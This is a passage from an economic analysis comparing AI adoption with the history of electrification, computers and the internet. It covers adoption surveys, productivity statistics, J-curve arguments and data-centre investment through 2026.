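The main reason for the delay was that old factories still worked. David and Wright find that replacing a working factory usually didn't pay before the 1920s, so owners often added motors to the equipment they already had. New factories could start with the better layout, and firms built many of them in the 1920s because conditions for investment were good. If factories last forty years and owners replace them only when they wear out, a new layout takes about twenty years to reach half of them, even if everyone agrees from the start that it's better.

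Cheap electricity also took decades to arrive. In 1909, factories still generated their own power for 64% of their motor capacity. Steam turbines and long-distance transmission then made large power stations much cheaper to run, and political changes allowed utilities to build regional networks beyond the control of individual towns. The real price of electricity fell substantially after about 1914, and by 1919 factories bought the power for 57% of their motor capacity.

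The machines had to change too. Manufacturers had designed machine tools for belts and pulleys, and an engineer complained in 1904 that electric drive would make no lasting progress until they redesigned the tools completely. Unit drive also needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive, because each motor had to handle its machine's maximum load.

Finally, factory owners had to learn what electricity was good for. Many at first saw it as a cheaper way to turn a shaft. The Detroit Edison Company's customers evidently needed help as well as power, because in 1905 the company offered to lend manufacturers motors and to do the engineering and installation for free.

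### Computers and the Solow paradox

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote in the *New York Times Book Review*, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." The puzzle became known as the Solow paradox. *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000) reports that American output per hour grew by about 3.1% a year from 1950 to 1972, but by only 0.8% a year from 1988 to 1996, when personal computers were filling offices.

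In his 1990 paper, David pointed out that the early electrical age would have looked just as disappointing. In 1899, 17 years after the first central power stations opened, about 3% of American homes had electric light and electricity drove less than 5% of factory machinery. He argued that computers, too, would need new equipment, skills and forms of organisation before they raised productivity much.

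Daniel Sichel, an economist at the Federal Reserve, gave a simpler explanation in 1997. Computers were growing quickly but were still a small part of the economy. Hardware earned about 0.9% of national income and grew by 17% a year, while software earned 0.7% and grew by 15%. Together they added only about 0.26 percentage points to annual growth. This explains why computers did not produce a boom, but it does not explain why the rest of productivity growth had collapsed.

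Other economists suspected that official statistics understated growth in real output because price indexes overstated inflation. An official commission concluded in the 1990s that the consumer price index overstated inflation by 1.1 percentage points a year. But a constant error lowers measured growth equally in every period, so it can't explain a slowdown. David calculated that the shift towards services, where output is harder to measure, accounts for only about 12% of the slowdown, even on extreme assumptions. The growing variety of new products may have made the error worse, but he thought that needed better evidence.

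### The revival of 1995 to 2004

Productivity growth picked up soon after the debate peaked. In *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s* (2000), Sichel and his colleague Stephen Oliner estimated the sources of the revival using growth accounting, the method Crafts applied to steam. They credited information technology (IT) with about two thirds of the one-percentage-point rise in productivity growth between the first and second halves of the 1990s.

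They later extended the calculation with David Byrne in *Is the Information Technology Revolution Over?* (2013). They separated the gains due to using IT equipment and software from those due to making them more efficiently. Figures are in percentage points of annual growth.

| Period | Growth in output per hour | From using IT | From making IT | From everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974–1995 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
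| 1995–2004 | 3.1 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| 2004–2012 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

On these figures, IT directly accounts for about half of the acceleration after 1995 and slightly more than half of the slowdown after 2004. The share could be larger, because "everything else" includes reorganisation that depended on computers. Walmart and its competitors, for example, used them to track stock and manage deliveries. The share could also be smaller if some firms that bought computers would have become more efficient anyway. The McKinsey Global Institute found in 2001 that six industries, including retail and wholesale trade, accounted for nearly all the acceleration, and it attributed much of it to competition and better management.

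These accounts have no separate entry for the internet. Communications equipment added only about a tenth of a point a year, even during the revival. Websites and online ordering also used computers and software, so some of the internet's contribution is counted under those entries, and any further savings would fall under "everything else". Nobody can say how much the internet contributed by itself, but it was at most the whole acceleration of 1.5 points a year, which also had other causes.

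Productivity growth fell back to its earlier rate after 2004, even though broadband and smartphones were still spreading. The 2008 financial crisis can't have started the slowdown, which began several years earlier. The computer revival ended after nine years, while industrial electrification seems to have had more lasting results. David and Wright suggest that the surge of the 1920s may have opened an era of high growth that continued into the 1970s.

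Cowen's forecast looks low even if AI turns out to be no more important than computers. After nine years of the computer revival, the extra 1.5 points a year had made output per hour about 14% higher than it would otherwise have been. Cowen expects AI to raise output by 16% over thirty years. If IT caused only half of the revival, it still added about 7% in nine years, a faster pace than Cowen expects from AI, although the revival didn't last for thirty years.

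### The productivity J-curve

In *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson argue that statistics can understate the benefits of a new technology at first and overstate them later. Firms that adopt a general-purpose technology spend heavily on redesigning work and training staff. This spending is an investment, because it raises output in later years, but statisticians mostly treat it as a running cost. Measured productivity therefore dips and later overshoots, roughly in the shape of a J.

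Suppose a firm has 100 workers, who each make one unit of output a year. It adopts free AI software and takes 10 workers off production for two years to reorganise the work and train the others. This effort adds nothing to output until the third year. From then on, each worker-year spent on it adds a quarter of a unit to annual output, so the 20 worker-years add 5 units a year.

| Year | Units for sale | Worker-years spent on reorganisation | Measured output per worker |
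|---|---|---|---|
| Before adoption | 100 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 90 | 10 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 90 | 10 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 105 | 0 | 1.05 |

In the first two years, statisticians record a 10% fall in productivity, although the firm's workers are as productive as before if one counts the 10 units' worth of know-how they build each year. In the third year, measured output per worker rises 17%, from 0.90 to 1.05, but the real gain over the starting level is 5%.

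Statisticians also credit the whole 5% gain to total factor productivity because they recorded no new capital, when the gain is the return on earlier work. The two errors cancel if the firm keeps investing at the right rate. For example, if five workers were always updating the know-how, the firm would sell 100 units and measured total factor productivity would be correct.

Software is a real example of the problem. American statisticians began to count it as investment in the national accounts only in 1999, and they still don't count most of the training and reorganisation that come with it.

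Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson used share prices to estimate the missing investment. If investors value a firm at much more than its recorded assets, and the gap is larger at firms with more software, part of the gap may be know-how that accountants have missed. After correcting for unrecorded assets related to computer hardware and software, they estimated that American total factor productivity was 15.9% higher at the end of 2017 than the official figures showed.

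The mechanism is sound, but the estimate deserves caution because high share prices can reflect market power or investors' optimism as well as productive assets. A dip in productivity also doesn't prove that a surge will follow, since wasted spending causes the same dip. David warned in 2000 that firms adopting a new technology spend part of their money on "blind alleys" that they later abandon. If we ignore that waste, we could interpret any disappointing productivity figure as the start of a J-curve boom.

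### Which delays apply to AI

Offices don't have to be rebuilt for AI. Most people who work at a computer already have everything they need to use it, because the AI runs in distant data centres. Those have to be built, as power stations did, but a few large companies build them for everyone. In *Generally Faster* (2024), written while he was a visiting fellow at Google, the economist Andrew McAfee argued on these grounds that generative AI will raise productivity sooner than earlier general-purpose technologies did. Another reason he gave is that people can instruct it in ordinary language.

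Physical work still faces the old delay. A warehouse, farm or building site needs new machines before AI can do most of its work, and the owner may prefer to wait until the current ones wear out. Old software causes a milder delay in offices. A bank or hospital may keep it for decades because replacing it is risky.

Price is a smaller obstacle for AI than it was for electricity, when factories waited more than thirty years for cheap power from central stations. Zeytoon-Nejad (2026), in *AI and the Economy*, argues that developers can generally copy a trained model at low cost and serve millions of users with it, though he does not test how much this speeds up adoption. Running a model still takes computing power, and an AI that works on a task for hours needs far more of it than one that answers a question. But if the cost of a given level of performance keeps falling as fast as Tadepalli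 estimates, a use that is ten times too expensive today will pay for itself in about two and a half years.

Training and reorganisation are the strongest reasons to expect another long delay. In *Power and Prediction* (2022), the economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb compare most current uses of AI to an electric motor that replaced a steam engine but drove the same shaft, because the firm improves one task and leaves the rest of its work unchanged. They expect the large gains to come from redesigning whole systems, which takes longer because many people have to change how they work at the same time. For example, an insurer that uses AI to write its letters faster won't settle claims much sooner if each claim still waits a month for approval.

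However, the comparison with the motor understates what AI could save without any reorganisation. Devine estimates that driving the machines accounted for less than a tenth of a factory's costs, and probably only about a twentieth. Even a motor that replaced the steam engine for free could have cut total costs by only about 5%, so large gains had to come from a new layout. Wages are a much larger share of most firms' costs. If pay is 60% of a firm's costs and AI does half of the paid work at a tenth of the price, total costs fall by 27%, even if the firm changes nothing else.

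An AI worker could also fit into an organisation designed for people. It could take instructions by email, use the same programs as its colleagues and pass its work to the next person. Today's systems can do this for some tasks, but a firm that has to check their output, or divide each job into parts that AI can handle, still has to reorganise. The delay should therefore shrink as AI becomes able to do whole jobs. Unlike electric motors, AI may also help with the reorganisation, for example by connecting old software or teaching staff.

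In one survey of AI researchers, the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) attribute the later date partly to the time needed for economic deployment in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND that was drafted mainly by language models. But respondents were told to consider whether automation would be feasible, not whether firms would adopt it. The 69-year gap is therefore more likely to reflect how people respond to questions about tasks and occupations than a considered forecast of how long adoption will take.

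The historical record doesn't give a precise figure either, because the length of the delay depends on the starting point. The surge in factory productivity began about 37 years after Edison opened his first central stations. The productivity revival of 1995 came 24 years after the first commercial microprocessor and 14 years after IBM's first personal computer. If the same intervals applied from the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, AI's productivity surge would begin in about 2059, 2046 or 2036. Counting from the advances in neural networks around 2012 would make each date a decade earlier.

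## How fast the internet spread, and how fast AI is spreading

Forecasts based on electricity or computers assume that AI will spread through the economy about as slowly as those technologies did. Measured by how many people have used it, AI is spreading much faster. Within three years of ChatGPT's release, more than half of working-age Americans had used generative AI, which produces text, images or code on request. But workers still use AI in only a small share of their working hours, and that share matters more for output.

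### What an adoption curve measures

An adoption curve shows what share of possible users have taken up a technology at each date. It usually looks like a stretched S, because a few people start early, most follow within a fairly short period, and the rest join slowly. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, trace the method to the economist Zvi Griliches, who in 1957 fitted a curve of this form to the spread of hybrid corn:

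share = *K* / (1 + e^−(*a* + *bt*))

*K* is the ceiling, *a* sets the date of the rise, *b* sets its speed and *t* is time in years. The share takes 4.4/*b* years to go from 10% to 90% of the ceiling, or about nine years if *b* is 0.5. The ceiling is hard to estimate from early data, because a technology that will stop at 30% of households can start on almost the same path as one that will reach 95%.

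Someone who asks a chatbot one question a month also counts the same on the curve as someone who works with it all day. Economists therefore distinguish the extensive margin, which is how many people use a technology, from the intensive margin, which is how much each of them uses it. If 40% of workers use AI for one hour of a 40-hour week, AI is used in 1% of working hours. If the same people use it for 20 hours, that share rises to 20%, but the adoption curve stays the same.

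Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that the spread of technologies doesn't follow an S-curve when measured by how intensively people use them. Electricity is an example, because households kept buying appliances long after they had a connection.

### Delays over two centuries

In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2008) estimated how long countries took to adopt 15 technologies after their invention, using data on 166 countries from 1820 to 2003. The data showed usage but not arrival dates, so they inferred when each technology arrived from how its use grew afterwards. In their model, use grows quickly at first and then more slowly. American use of steam and motor ships was already growing slowly in the earliest data, which implies adoption in 1813, 25 years after the first American steamboat patent. Nigerian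 use was still growing quickly much later, which implies adoption in 1959.

The method produced usable estimates for 836 of the 1,278 country-technology pairs with enough data. The average adoption delay was 47 years, or 45 in the version that Comin and Hobijn published in 2010. The delay was 4.3 years shorter for each decade later that a technology was invented.

| Technology | Invention date used | Average delay (years) | Delay in the United States (years) |
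|---|---|---|---|
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 118 | 25 |
| Telephone | 1876 | 54 | 2 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 57 | 20 |
| Cars | 1885 | 46 | 15 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 8 |
| Internet | 1983 | 8 | 5 |

The American delays shortened much less regularly than the averages, so a good part of the worldwide acceleration came from other countries catching up with the leaders. Fink and colleagues found the same pattern in newer data, where the delay fell by about 1.2% for each year later a technology was invented in developing economies, but by only 0.7% in advanced ones. The worldwide trend is therefore weaker evidence about how fast AI will spread in the United States than it first appears.

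Because the data end in 2003, they also make the newest technologies seem to have spread faster than they did. A country that first took up the internet in 2010 can't appear in the sample, so the average of eight years leaves out the slowest countries. This can't explain the whole trend, because Comin and Hobijn found that adoption lags shortened at almost the same rate before and after 1950.

Fink and colleagues extended the exercise to 31 technologies in 139 countries and found an average delay of 41 years. The internet took 6 years and fourth-generation (4G) mobile networks took 2, but electric cars took 37 and solar power took 56. Part of the difference is that cars and solar panels are expensive equipment. The rest may come from the choice of starting date, because the study dates the electric car from a 1973 General Motors prototype but 4G from its commercial launch. A count for AI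 could similarly start with an early neural network or with ChatGPT, which came decades later.

A technology that arrives quickly can still take a long time to matter much. Comin and Hobijn date the arrival of electricity in the United States to about 1902, when it drove few factory machines. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2018) found that poor countries had been catching up with rich ones in how soon they first adopted technologies, but falling further behind in how widely they used them. In its model, these changes account for 80% of the divergence in incomes between rich and poor countries since 1820.

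### The internet in American homes and firms

The Census Bureau began asking about computers at home in 1984 and about internet access in 1997. The figure for 2003 comes from *Net continues making inroads in usage* (2005), a news report on a later Census survey.

| Year | Homes with a computer | Homes with internet access |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 8.2% | – |
| 1989 | 15.0% | – |
| 1993 | 22.8% | – |
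| 1997 | 36.6% | 18.0% |
| 1998 | 42.1% | 26.2% |
| 2000 | 51.0% | 41.5% |
| 2003 | – | 55% |

Computers took sixteen years to spread from 8% of homes to 51%. The internet went from 18% to 55% in six years, partly because many homes already had a computer and needed only a phone line and a subscription to go online. The number of homes online was about half the number with a computer in 1997 and about four fifths in 2000.

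People also found more uses for the internet. The share of adults who got news, weather or sports online rose from 7% in 1997 to 40% in 2003.

Firms connected to the internet quickly but changed their operations much more slowly. *Digital Dispersion* (Forman, Goldfarb and Greenstein, 2002) covers 86,879 American business sites with at least 100 employees at the end of 2000. It separates basic use, such as email and browsing, from advanced use that changed how the business worked, such as electronic commerce. Nearly nine in ten sites had basic use, but only about one in eight had advanced use. Measuring only whether firms used the internet would have made the transition look almost complete.

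### Surveys of people who use AI

The best evidence on individual use comes from the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming. Every quarter since August 2024, they have asked a nationally representative online sample of Americans aged 18 to 64 whether they use generative AI at work and elsewhere, and how intensively.

In *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, Bick, Blandin and Deming reported that 39.4% of respondents used generative AI in August 2024. Their update a year later, *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* (2025), put the figure at 54.6%. The update reports a rise of 10 percentage points in twelve months, which implies a starting figure of about 45% rather than 39.4%. Some of the apparent growth between the two papers therefore probably reflects changes to the survey.

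Use at work is lower. The August 2024 figures come from the first paper, and the later ones come from *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a note for the Federal Reserve.

| Workers using generative AI for their job | August 2024 | November 2024 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At all | 28% | 31% | 41% |
| At least once in the past week | 24% | 26% | 35% |
| Daily in the past week | 11% | 9% | 12% |

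Daily use grew by about a third in the year to November 2025, as fast as overall use. But the daily share was hardly higher than in the first survey, so some of the growth could be noise. According to the writer Dror Poleg's tracker, nearly four in ten employed adults had used AI for work in the past week by the second quarter of 2026.

AI has spread faster than personal computers or the internet did in their early years. In 1984, three years after IBM released its first personal computer, 8% of homes had a computer. In 1998, about three years after the internet opened fully to commercial traffic, 26% of homes were online. These figures count homes and the AI figures count people, but that difference can't explain so large a gap. Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, estimate that the internet took around five years to reach the level of adoption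 that AI reached in two.

Generative AI's lead over the personal computer is smaller at work. The St. Louis Fed's *New Survey Findings on AI Adoption and Its Effects on Employment* describes generative AI as spreading about as rapidly as personal computers did in the 1980s. The computer's spread looks slow only if one counts homes, because offices bought computers long before most families did.

Adoption looks more modest when measured by hours of use. Bick and colleagues estimated that workers used generative AI during 5.7% of working hours in August 2025, up from 4.1% in November 2024. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) calls adoption widespread but shallow. In more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI, but at least half do in only 40% of occupations. In more than 40% of job tasks, at least a fifth of the people who do the task use AI for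 it, but at least half do in less than 3% of tasks.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in November 2023 and 800 million in October 2025. These worldwide counts include anyone who asked a single question in a week, and they don't show how many people used it for work.

### Surveys of firms

The Census Bureau surveys 1.2 million American businesses in rotation and publishes new results every two weeks. Until late 2025, it asked whether a business had used AI in the past two weeks "in producing goods or services". By that measure, the share of firms using AI rose by 68% in the year to September 2025, from a little under 6% to a little under 10%.

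In November 2025 the Bureau began asking about AI in any business function, which added uses such as marketing and accounting. The reported share rose from 10% to about 18% by the end of the year, mostly because of the new wording. In manufacturing, the share more than doubled under the new question, too large a change for actual use to explain in a few weeks. The overall share has since risen to 22%, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (August 2026).

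Executives give far higher figures. In November 2025 the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta asked senior managers whether their firms used AI. Allen reports that firms employing 78% of the workforce used AI, and that firms employing 54% used language models, the technology behind ChatGPT.

These figures can all be roughly right because they measure different things. The Census Bureau counts each firm once, and 95% of American firms have fewer than 50 employees. These small firms employ only about 27% of workers. Suppose 15% of small firms and 80% of larger firms use AI. Then 18% of all firms use AI, but the firms using it employ 63% of the workforce.

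A worker survey gives a figure between those of the two kinds of firm survey because a firm can count as a user when only a few of its employees use AI. Some workers also use AI without telling their managers, which raises the worker figure relative to both firm figures. Around a tenth of those who answer the Census survey for their firms say they don't know whether the firm uses AI, while executives may feel pressure to say that theirs does.

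Survey design can even change which region appears to be ahead. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* that worker surveys find more AI use in the United States than in Europe, while firm surveys find the reverse. Any claim about how far AI has spread therefore has to specify who answered and what counted as use. Hours of use are more informative about economic growth than any of these shares, but few surveys measure them.

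### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave the most developed argument for slow diffusion in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed the world over decades. They separate four processes that run at different speeds:

- Researchers invent new methods, such as a better way to train language models.
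- Companies turn the methods into products that people can rely on.
- People and firms start to use the products.
- Firms, professions and laws reorganise around them.

Methods can improve very fast without speeding up the later stages much. A new model might pass a bar exam, for example, but a law firm still needs software that handles its documents, staff who know when to trust the model, and insurers who will cover its mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor expect reorganisation to take decades because it depends on how fast people and institutions change.

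They expect AI to spread most slowly where errors can kill people. One of their examples is a widely used tool for predicting sepsis in hospital patients. Its developer reported good results, but when outside researchers tested it, it missed two thirds of cases and raised many false alarms. Failures like this give hospitals and regulators good reason to demand evidence from real patients, which takes time to collect however capable the AI is.

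They also dispute the comparison with the personal computer, because it treats someone who paid well over a thousand dollars for a computer in 1981 the same as someone who tries a free chatbot, and ignores how many hours each person uses the technology. They cite an estimate from the 2024 survey that AI assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of American working hours.

Most of the recent evidence on depth of use supports them. AI has reached most occupations, but few people rely on it for most of their tasks, much as the internet had reached most large business sites by 2000 but had changed few of them. The differences between sectors are also roughly what they would predict. In the Census survey, 33% of firms in professional services and 30% in finance reported using AI at the end of 2025, with health care behind both. Caution about safety could explain this gap, but so could the simpler fact that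 finance and consulting involve more work at a computer.

The argument is weaker on how long reorganisation will last. AI use is still shallow three years after ChatGPT's release, as it would be early in either a slow or a fast transition. The 2025 estimate of 5.7% of working hours is already above the cited range, although the two estimates may not be fully comparable. If the share kept growing at the pace of those nine months, about 50% a year, AI would be used in half of all working hours by about 2031. Nobody knows whether growth will continue at that pace, and the easiest uses usually come first, but the surveys don't rule it out.

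### Whether AI can speed its own adoption

The most important reply is that AI could do much of the work of adoption itself. Firms have always needed skilled people to work out how to use a new technology, and those people have been scarce. Appel and colleagues credit the economist Anton Korinek with observing that AI might take over this role. It could connect old software, train staff, organize a firm's records and document its procedures.

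How much time this saves depends on what causes the delay. Suppose a hospital needs 24 months to introduce an AI system, with 15 for software and data and 9 for approvals and trials. If AI does the software and data work ten times faster, the project takes 10.5 months. Even if that work took no time, approvals and trials would still take 9 months. The reply is therefore strong for an insurer delayed by messy databases but weak for a hospital waiting for evidence from patients. This is consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's view that safety-critical uses will come last.

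Appel and colleagues studied how customers use Claude, the AI made by their employer, Anthropic. Businesses that connect their own software to Claude handed tasks over to it, rather than working through them with it, in 77% of uses, compared with about half in the chat application. The share of chat conversations in which people delegated a whole task rose from 27% to 39% in the eight months to August 2025. Customers also used Claude more to write new code and less to fix errors. So AI is doing some of the work that integration requires, at least for these early adopters.

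The same study found that AI needs information about the firm to do complex tasks, and that this information is often scattered across old systems or known only to a few employees. Better models may not solve this problem, because AI can help to organise written records but can't use knowledge that nobody has written down. Some firms may have to modernise their data at considerable cost before AI is much use to them.

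The optimists' best evidence comes from AI companies such as Anthropic, which is rapidly automating its research. But few other organisations could reorganise as quickly. Anthropic employs enthusiastic programmers, knows the technology better than its customers do, and doesn't need permission to change how it writes software.

If AI were already making adoption much easier for everyone else, the share of firms using it in the Census figures should be growing faster. The share grew by 68% in the last year of the old survey question, and under the new one it has grown from 18% to 22% in about eight months, or about 35% a year. The comparison is imperfect because the question changed and growth rates tend to fall as a share gets larger, but there is no sign that first use is accelerating. AI might still be speeding up the deeper changes inside firms that already use it, which the Census question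 doesn't measure.

New companies may matter more than existing ones, because they can design their work around AI from the start and take customers from rivals that are slow to reorganise. Allen cites research showing that the number of new AI-related businesses jumped in 2023. New companies could shorten the delay where customers can switch easily, but regulation could still slow them in fields such as health care, where new hospitals face the same regulators as existing ones.

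### What fast adoption implies for growth

A free service on devices that people already own will spread quickly even if it does little to raise output. Somebody who spent a month's wages on a computer in 1981 must have expected a large benefit. Trying ChatGPT takes only a few minutes, so people will do it for a small benefit or out of curiosity. The number of ChatGPT users is therefore much weaker evidence of AI's economic value than the same number of computer buyers would have been of the computer's.

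If people use AI in 5.7% of working hours and it makes those hours 30% more productive, output per hour rises by roughly 1.7%. Spread over three years, that would add nearly 0.6 percentage points to annual growth, about what Cowen forecasts. The 30% is only an assumption, and AI would stop adding to growth once use stopped rising, unless the AI itself kept improving. To add several percentage points a year to growth for a decade, AI would have to spread to most working hours or raise productivity far more in the hours when people already use it.

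An AI company can give a better model to hundreds of millions of people in a day, because they already have accounts and know how to ask for things. If a future model could do most office work reliably, getting access to it would hardly delay its use, though reorganisation, regulation and the supply of computing power still would. Present adoption therefore makes a fast takeoff somewhat easier, but it isn't evidence that one has begun.

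Surveys of users will also become less informative if AI starts to work without a human user. A firm could double overnight the work it gives to AI agents while the share of its employees using AI stayed the same, or fell because the firm had fewer employees. Allen suggests tracking how much text AI models process for customers and what customers pay for it, which would capture this kind of use. Good public data on these measures don't yet exist, so a rapid change in this use might show up first in company revenues or output statistics.

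## AI in productivity data and in forecasts of growth

American output per hour has grown faster since 2023 than in the previous two decades, but AI probably accounts for only a small part of the increase. Forecasts of how much AI will add to annual growth over the next ten years range from less than a tenth of a percentage point to a little over one point. Most of them start from the tasks people do today and assume that AI will not be much better than it was when the forecasts were made.

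### The latest figures

Every quarter the US Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates output per hour in the nonfarm business sector, which excludes farms, government and households. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports the latest estimate, that productivity grew at an annual rate of 3.6% between July and September, or about 0.9% over the three months. Productivity grew by 2.1% over the year to the third quarter, the figure in the headline of the Bureau's own summary, *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Since late 2019 it has grown by an average of 2.2% a year, compared with 1.5% between 2007 and 2019.

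A single quarter of productivity growth is weak evidence, partly because the Bureau of Labor Statistics revises its estimates. The March edition of its *Productivity and Costs* (2026) put growth in the last quarter of 2025 at 2.8%. An article in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, *Rast produktivnosti zaradi UI ne bo dosegla ravni računalniške revolucije*, later gave 1.8% for the same quarter. The August edition of *Productivity and Costs* (2026) put growth in the second quarter of 2026 at 1.4%, which the Bureau has since raised to 2.1%.

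Even with perfectly accurate figures, it would take years to detect a new trend. Suppose that quarterly growth rates typically differ from their long-run average by 3 percentage points. The average of 16 quarters then has a margin of error of about 1.5 points. It would therefore take four years of data to distinguish 3% growth from 1.5% with reasonable confidence.

*Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?*, an analysis from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, uses a model in which the economy switches between periods of high and low productivity growth. The data don't yet provide strong evidence of a switch. But they were similarly mixed early in the computer-driven productivity revival of the 1990s, so the analysis ends with cautious optimism.

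Erik Brynjolfsson, one of the economists behind the J-curve, is more confident. The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity* reports his estimate, made early in 2026, that productivity had grown by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double the average of the previous decade. He concluded that the economy was leaving the investment phase of the J-curve and entering a "harvest phase". He relied partly on a figure of 3.7% for GDP growth in the last quarter of 2025. The official estimate published soon afterwards was 1.4%, although a government shutdown had lowered it. The Decoder adds that Brynjolfsson co-founded a company that helps businesses adopt AI.

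Later revisions have also weakened his case. The Bureau now estimates that productivity grew by 3.2% in 2024 and 2.3% in 2025, according to *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami*, an article in the Polish newspaper Parkiet. Growth was 2.1% in the latest year, so it has slowed while the use of AI has spread. A harvest phase should bring faster growth, although AI's contribution may have grown while other influences faded.

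Growth in total output has hardly increased. Li (2026), in *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation*, puts GDP growth in the year to mid-2026 at 2.1%, close to the San Francisco Fed's estimate of a 2% trend. Higher productivity has made up for slow growth in hours worked. Measured by output, takeoff has not begun in the United States.

### What else could explain the rise

Output per hour can rise without any improvement in technique. If a repair shop gets more customers, so that its mechanics are busy for 90% of the day instead of 80%, output per hour rises by 12.5%, although nobody repairs cars any faster. As The Overshoot explains, economists at the San Francisco Fed therefore calculate a version of total factor productivity that also subtracts the effect of busier people and machines.

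International Business Times' *America's Productivity Is Growing At Its Fastest Pace In Decades* (2026) reports the bank's breakdown of productivity growth. Output per hour in the business sector grew by 2.5% a year from early 2023 to mid-2026, compared with 1.5% from 2005 to 2022 and 3.3% from 1996 to 2004. Investment and more intensive use of labour and equipment contributed 1.3 points a year, nearly double their earlier contribution. If they contributed about 0.7 points before, they explain roughly 0.6 points of the one-point acceleration, which leaves only about 0.4 points a year for better technology of every kind, including AI.

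Most of that improvement seems to have come early in the period. Delo reports that the bank's adjusted measure rose only 0.2% in the year to the last quarter of 2025. Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, calculates that total factor productivity fell in 2026. He gave this estimate to the Chinese journalist Feng (2026) for *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* ("Has AI really raised productivity?").

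Changes in who works also affect measured productivity. Mint's *The AI productivity boom is not here (yet)* (2026) points to tighter immigration policy, which has removed many workers from farming and construction, where output per hour is relatively low. If nine workers produce $100 an hour each and a tenth produces $40, the average is $94. When the tenth leaves, the average rises to $100, a gain of about 6%, even though none of the others produces more. Mint also notes that the gap between output growth and employment growth in 2025, which optimists cited as a sign of AI, was not unusual, since the gap has been at least two percentage points in nearly a third of years since 1950.

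The timing also counts against the view that AI caused the acceleration. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve Board economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude that AI's effect on total productivity appears small so far, and they attribute the recent rise mostly to factors that predate generative AI. They still expect AI to have large and lasting effects, and think productivity growth may rise further as firms learn to use it.

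Jason Furman, who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, told Feng that AI may have added roughly half a percentage point to productivity in total since 2019. Productivity has risen by about 15% over that period, so on his estimate AI accounts for around a thirtieth of the rise. Realtid's *AI ökar tempot*, a Swedish news article, gives a similar range of 0.25 to 0.5 points without identifying the source of the estimate.

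### Data centres

AI also raises output before anyone uses it, because companies have to build data centres. Furman estimated that spending on data centres and related equipment accounted for about 90% of American GDP growth in the first half of 2025. But Mint points out that such calculations don't subtract imports. If a company spends $100 million on a data centre, including $60 million on imported chips, investment rises by $100 million, net exports fall by $60 million and GDP rises by $40 million.

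*What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) gives a much lower figure for a later period, reporting that AI investment accounted for about a fifth of the 2.2% growth in GDP over the year to the last quarter of 2025. The two estimates cover different dates and probably different kinds of spending, so they don't directly contradict each other. Either way, the boom shows that companies expect AI to be valuable, but not that the businesses using it have become more productive.

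The most striking figure in favour of an AI effect is the growth of output per worker in the information sector, though data centres complicate its interpretation. *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, 2026) reports that this grew by 13.7% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, compared with 2.2% in the whole economy and an average of 7.7% in the sector since 2010. The bank suggests that the faster growth may be an early sign of gains from AI.

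The sector covers publishing, broadcasting and telecommunications as well as data centres, which produce a great deal with very few staff. Building more data centres raises the sector's output per worker even if programmers and journalists work as before. The sector also employs only 1.8% of American workers. The bank's figures imply that each produces about four times as much as the average worker, so the sector accounts for roughly 7% of output. Even if AI caused all six points of the sector's extra growth, it would have added only about 0.4 points to growth in the whole economy.

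Comparisons between industries provide somewhat better evidence. *Where is AI showing up in the productivity data?*, by the economics columnist Keynes, describes an analysis that the St. Louis Fed published, based partly on a survey of how much time AI saved workers. The analysis compared each industry's productivity growth after ChatGPT's release with its trend from 2015 to 2019. Productivity had sped up most in the industries where workers reported saving the most time, and the correlation strengthened slightly when the data were updated to the third quarter of 2025.

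Subtracting the earlier trend answers the objection that technology firms always grow faster, but something else, such as a recovery in demand for software, could still have helped the same industries after 2022. Workers may also spend the time AI saves them on things that don't raise output. The result is what we would expect if AI were starting to help, but it doesn't show by how much.

### From more code to more output

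A study by He and colleagues followed 802 developers and found that they submitted pull requests (proposed changes to a shared program) at 2.09 times the baseline rate. If each request were worth as much as before, AI would have doubled these developers' productivity. But a developer can split the same work into more requests, and a colleague still has to review each one.

According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026), the economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180%, while the number of software releases rose by only 30%. Downloads didn't rise correspondingly.

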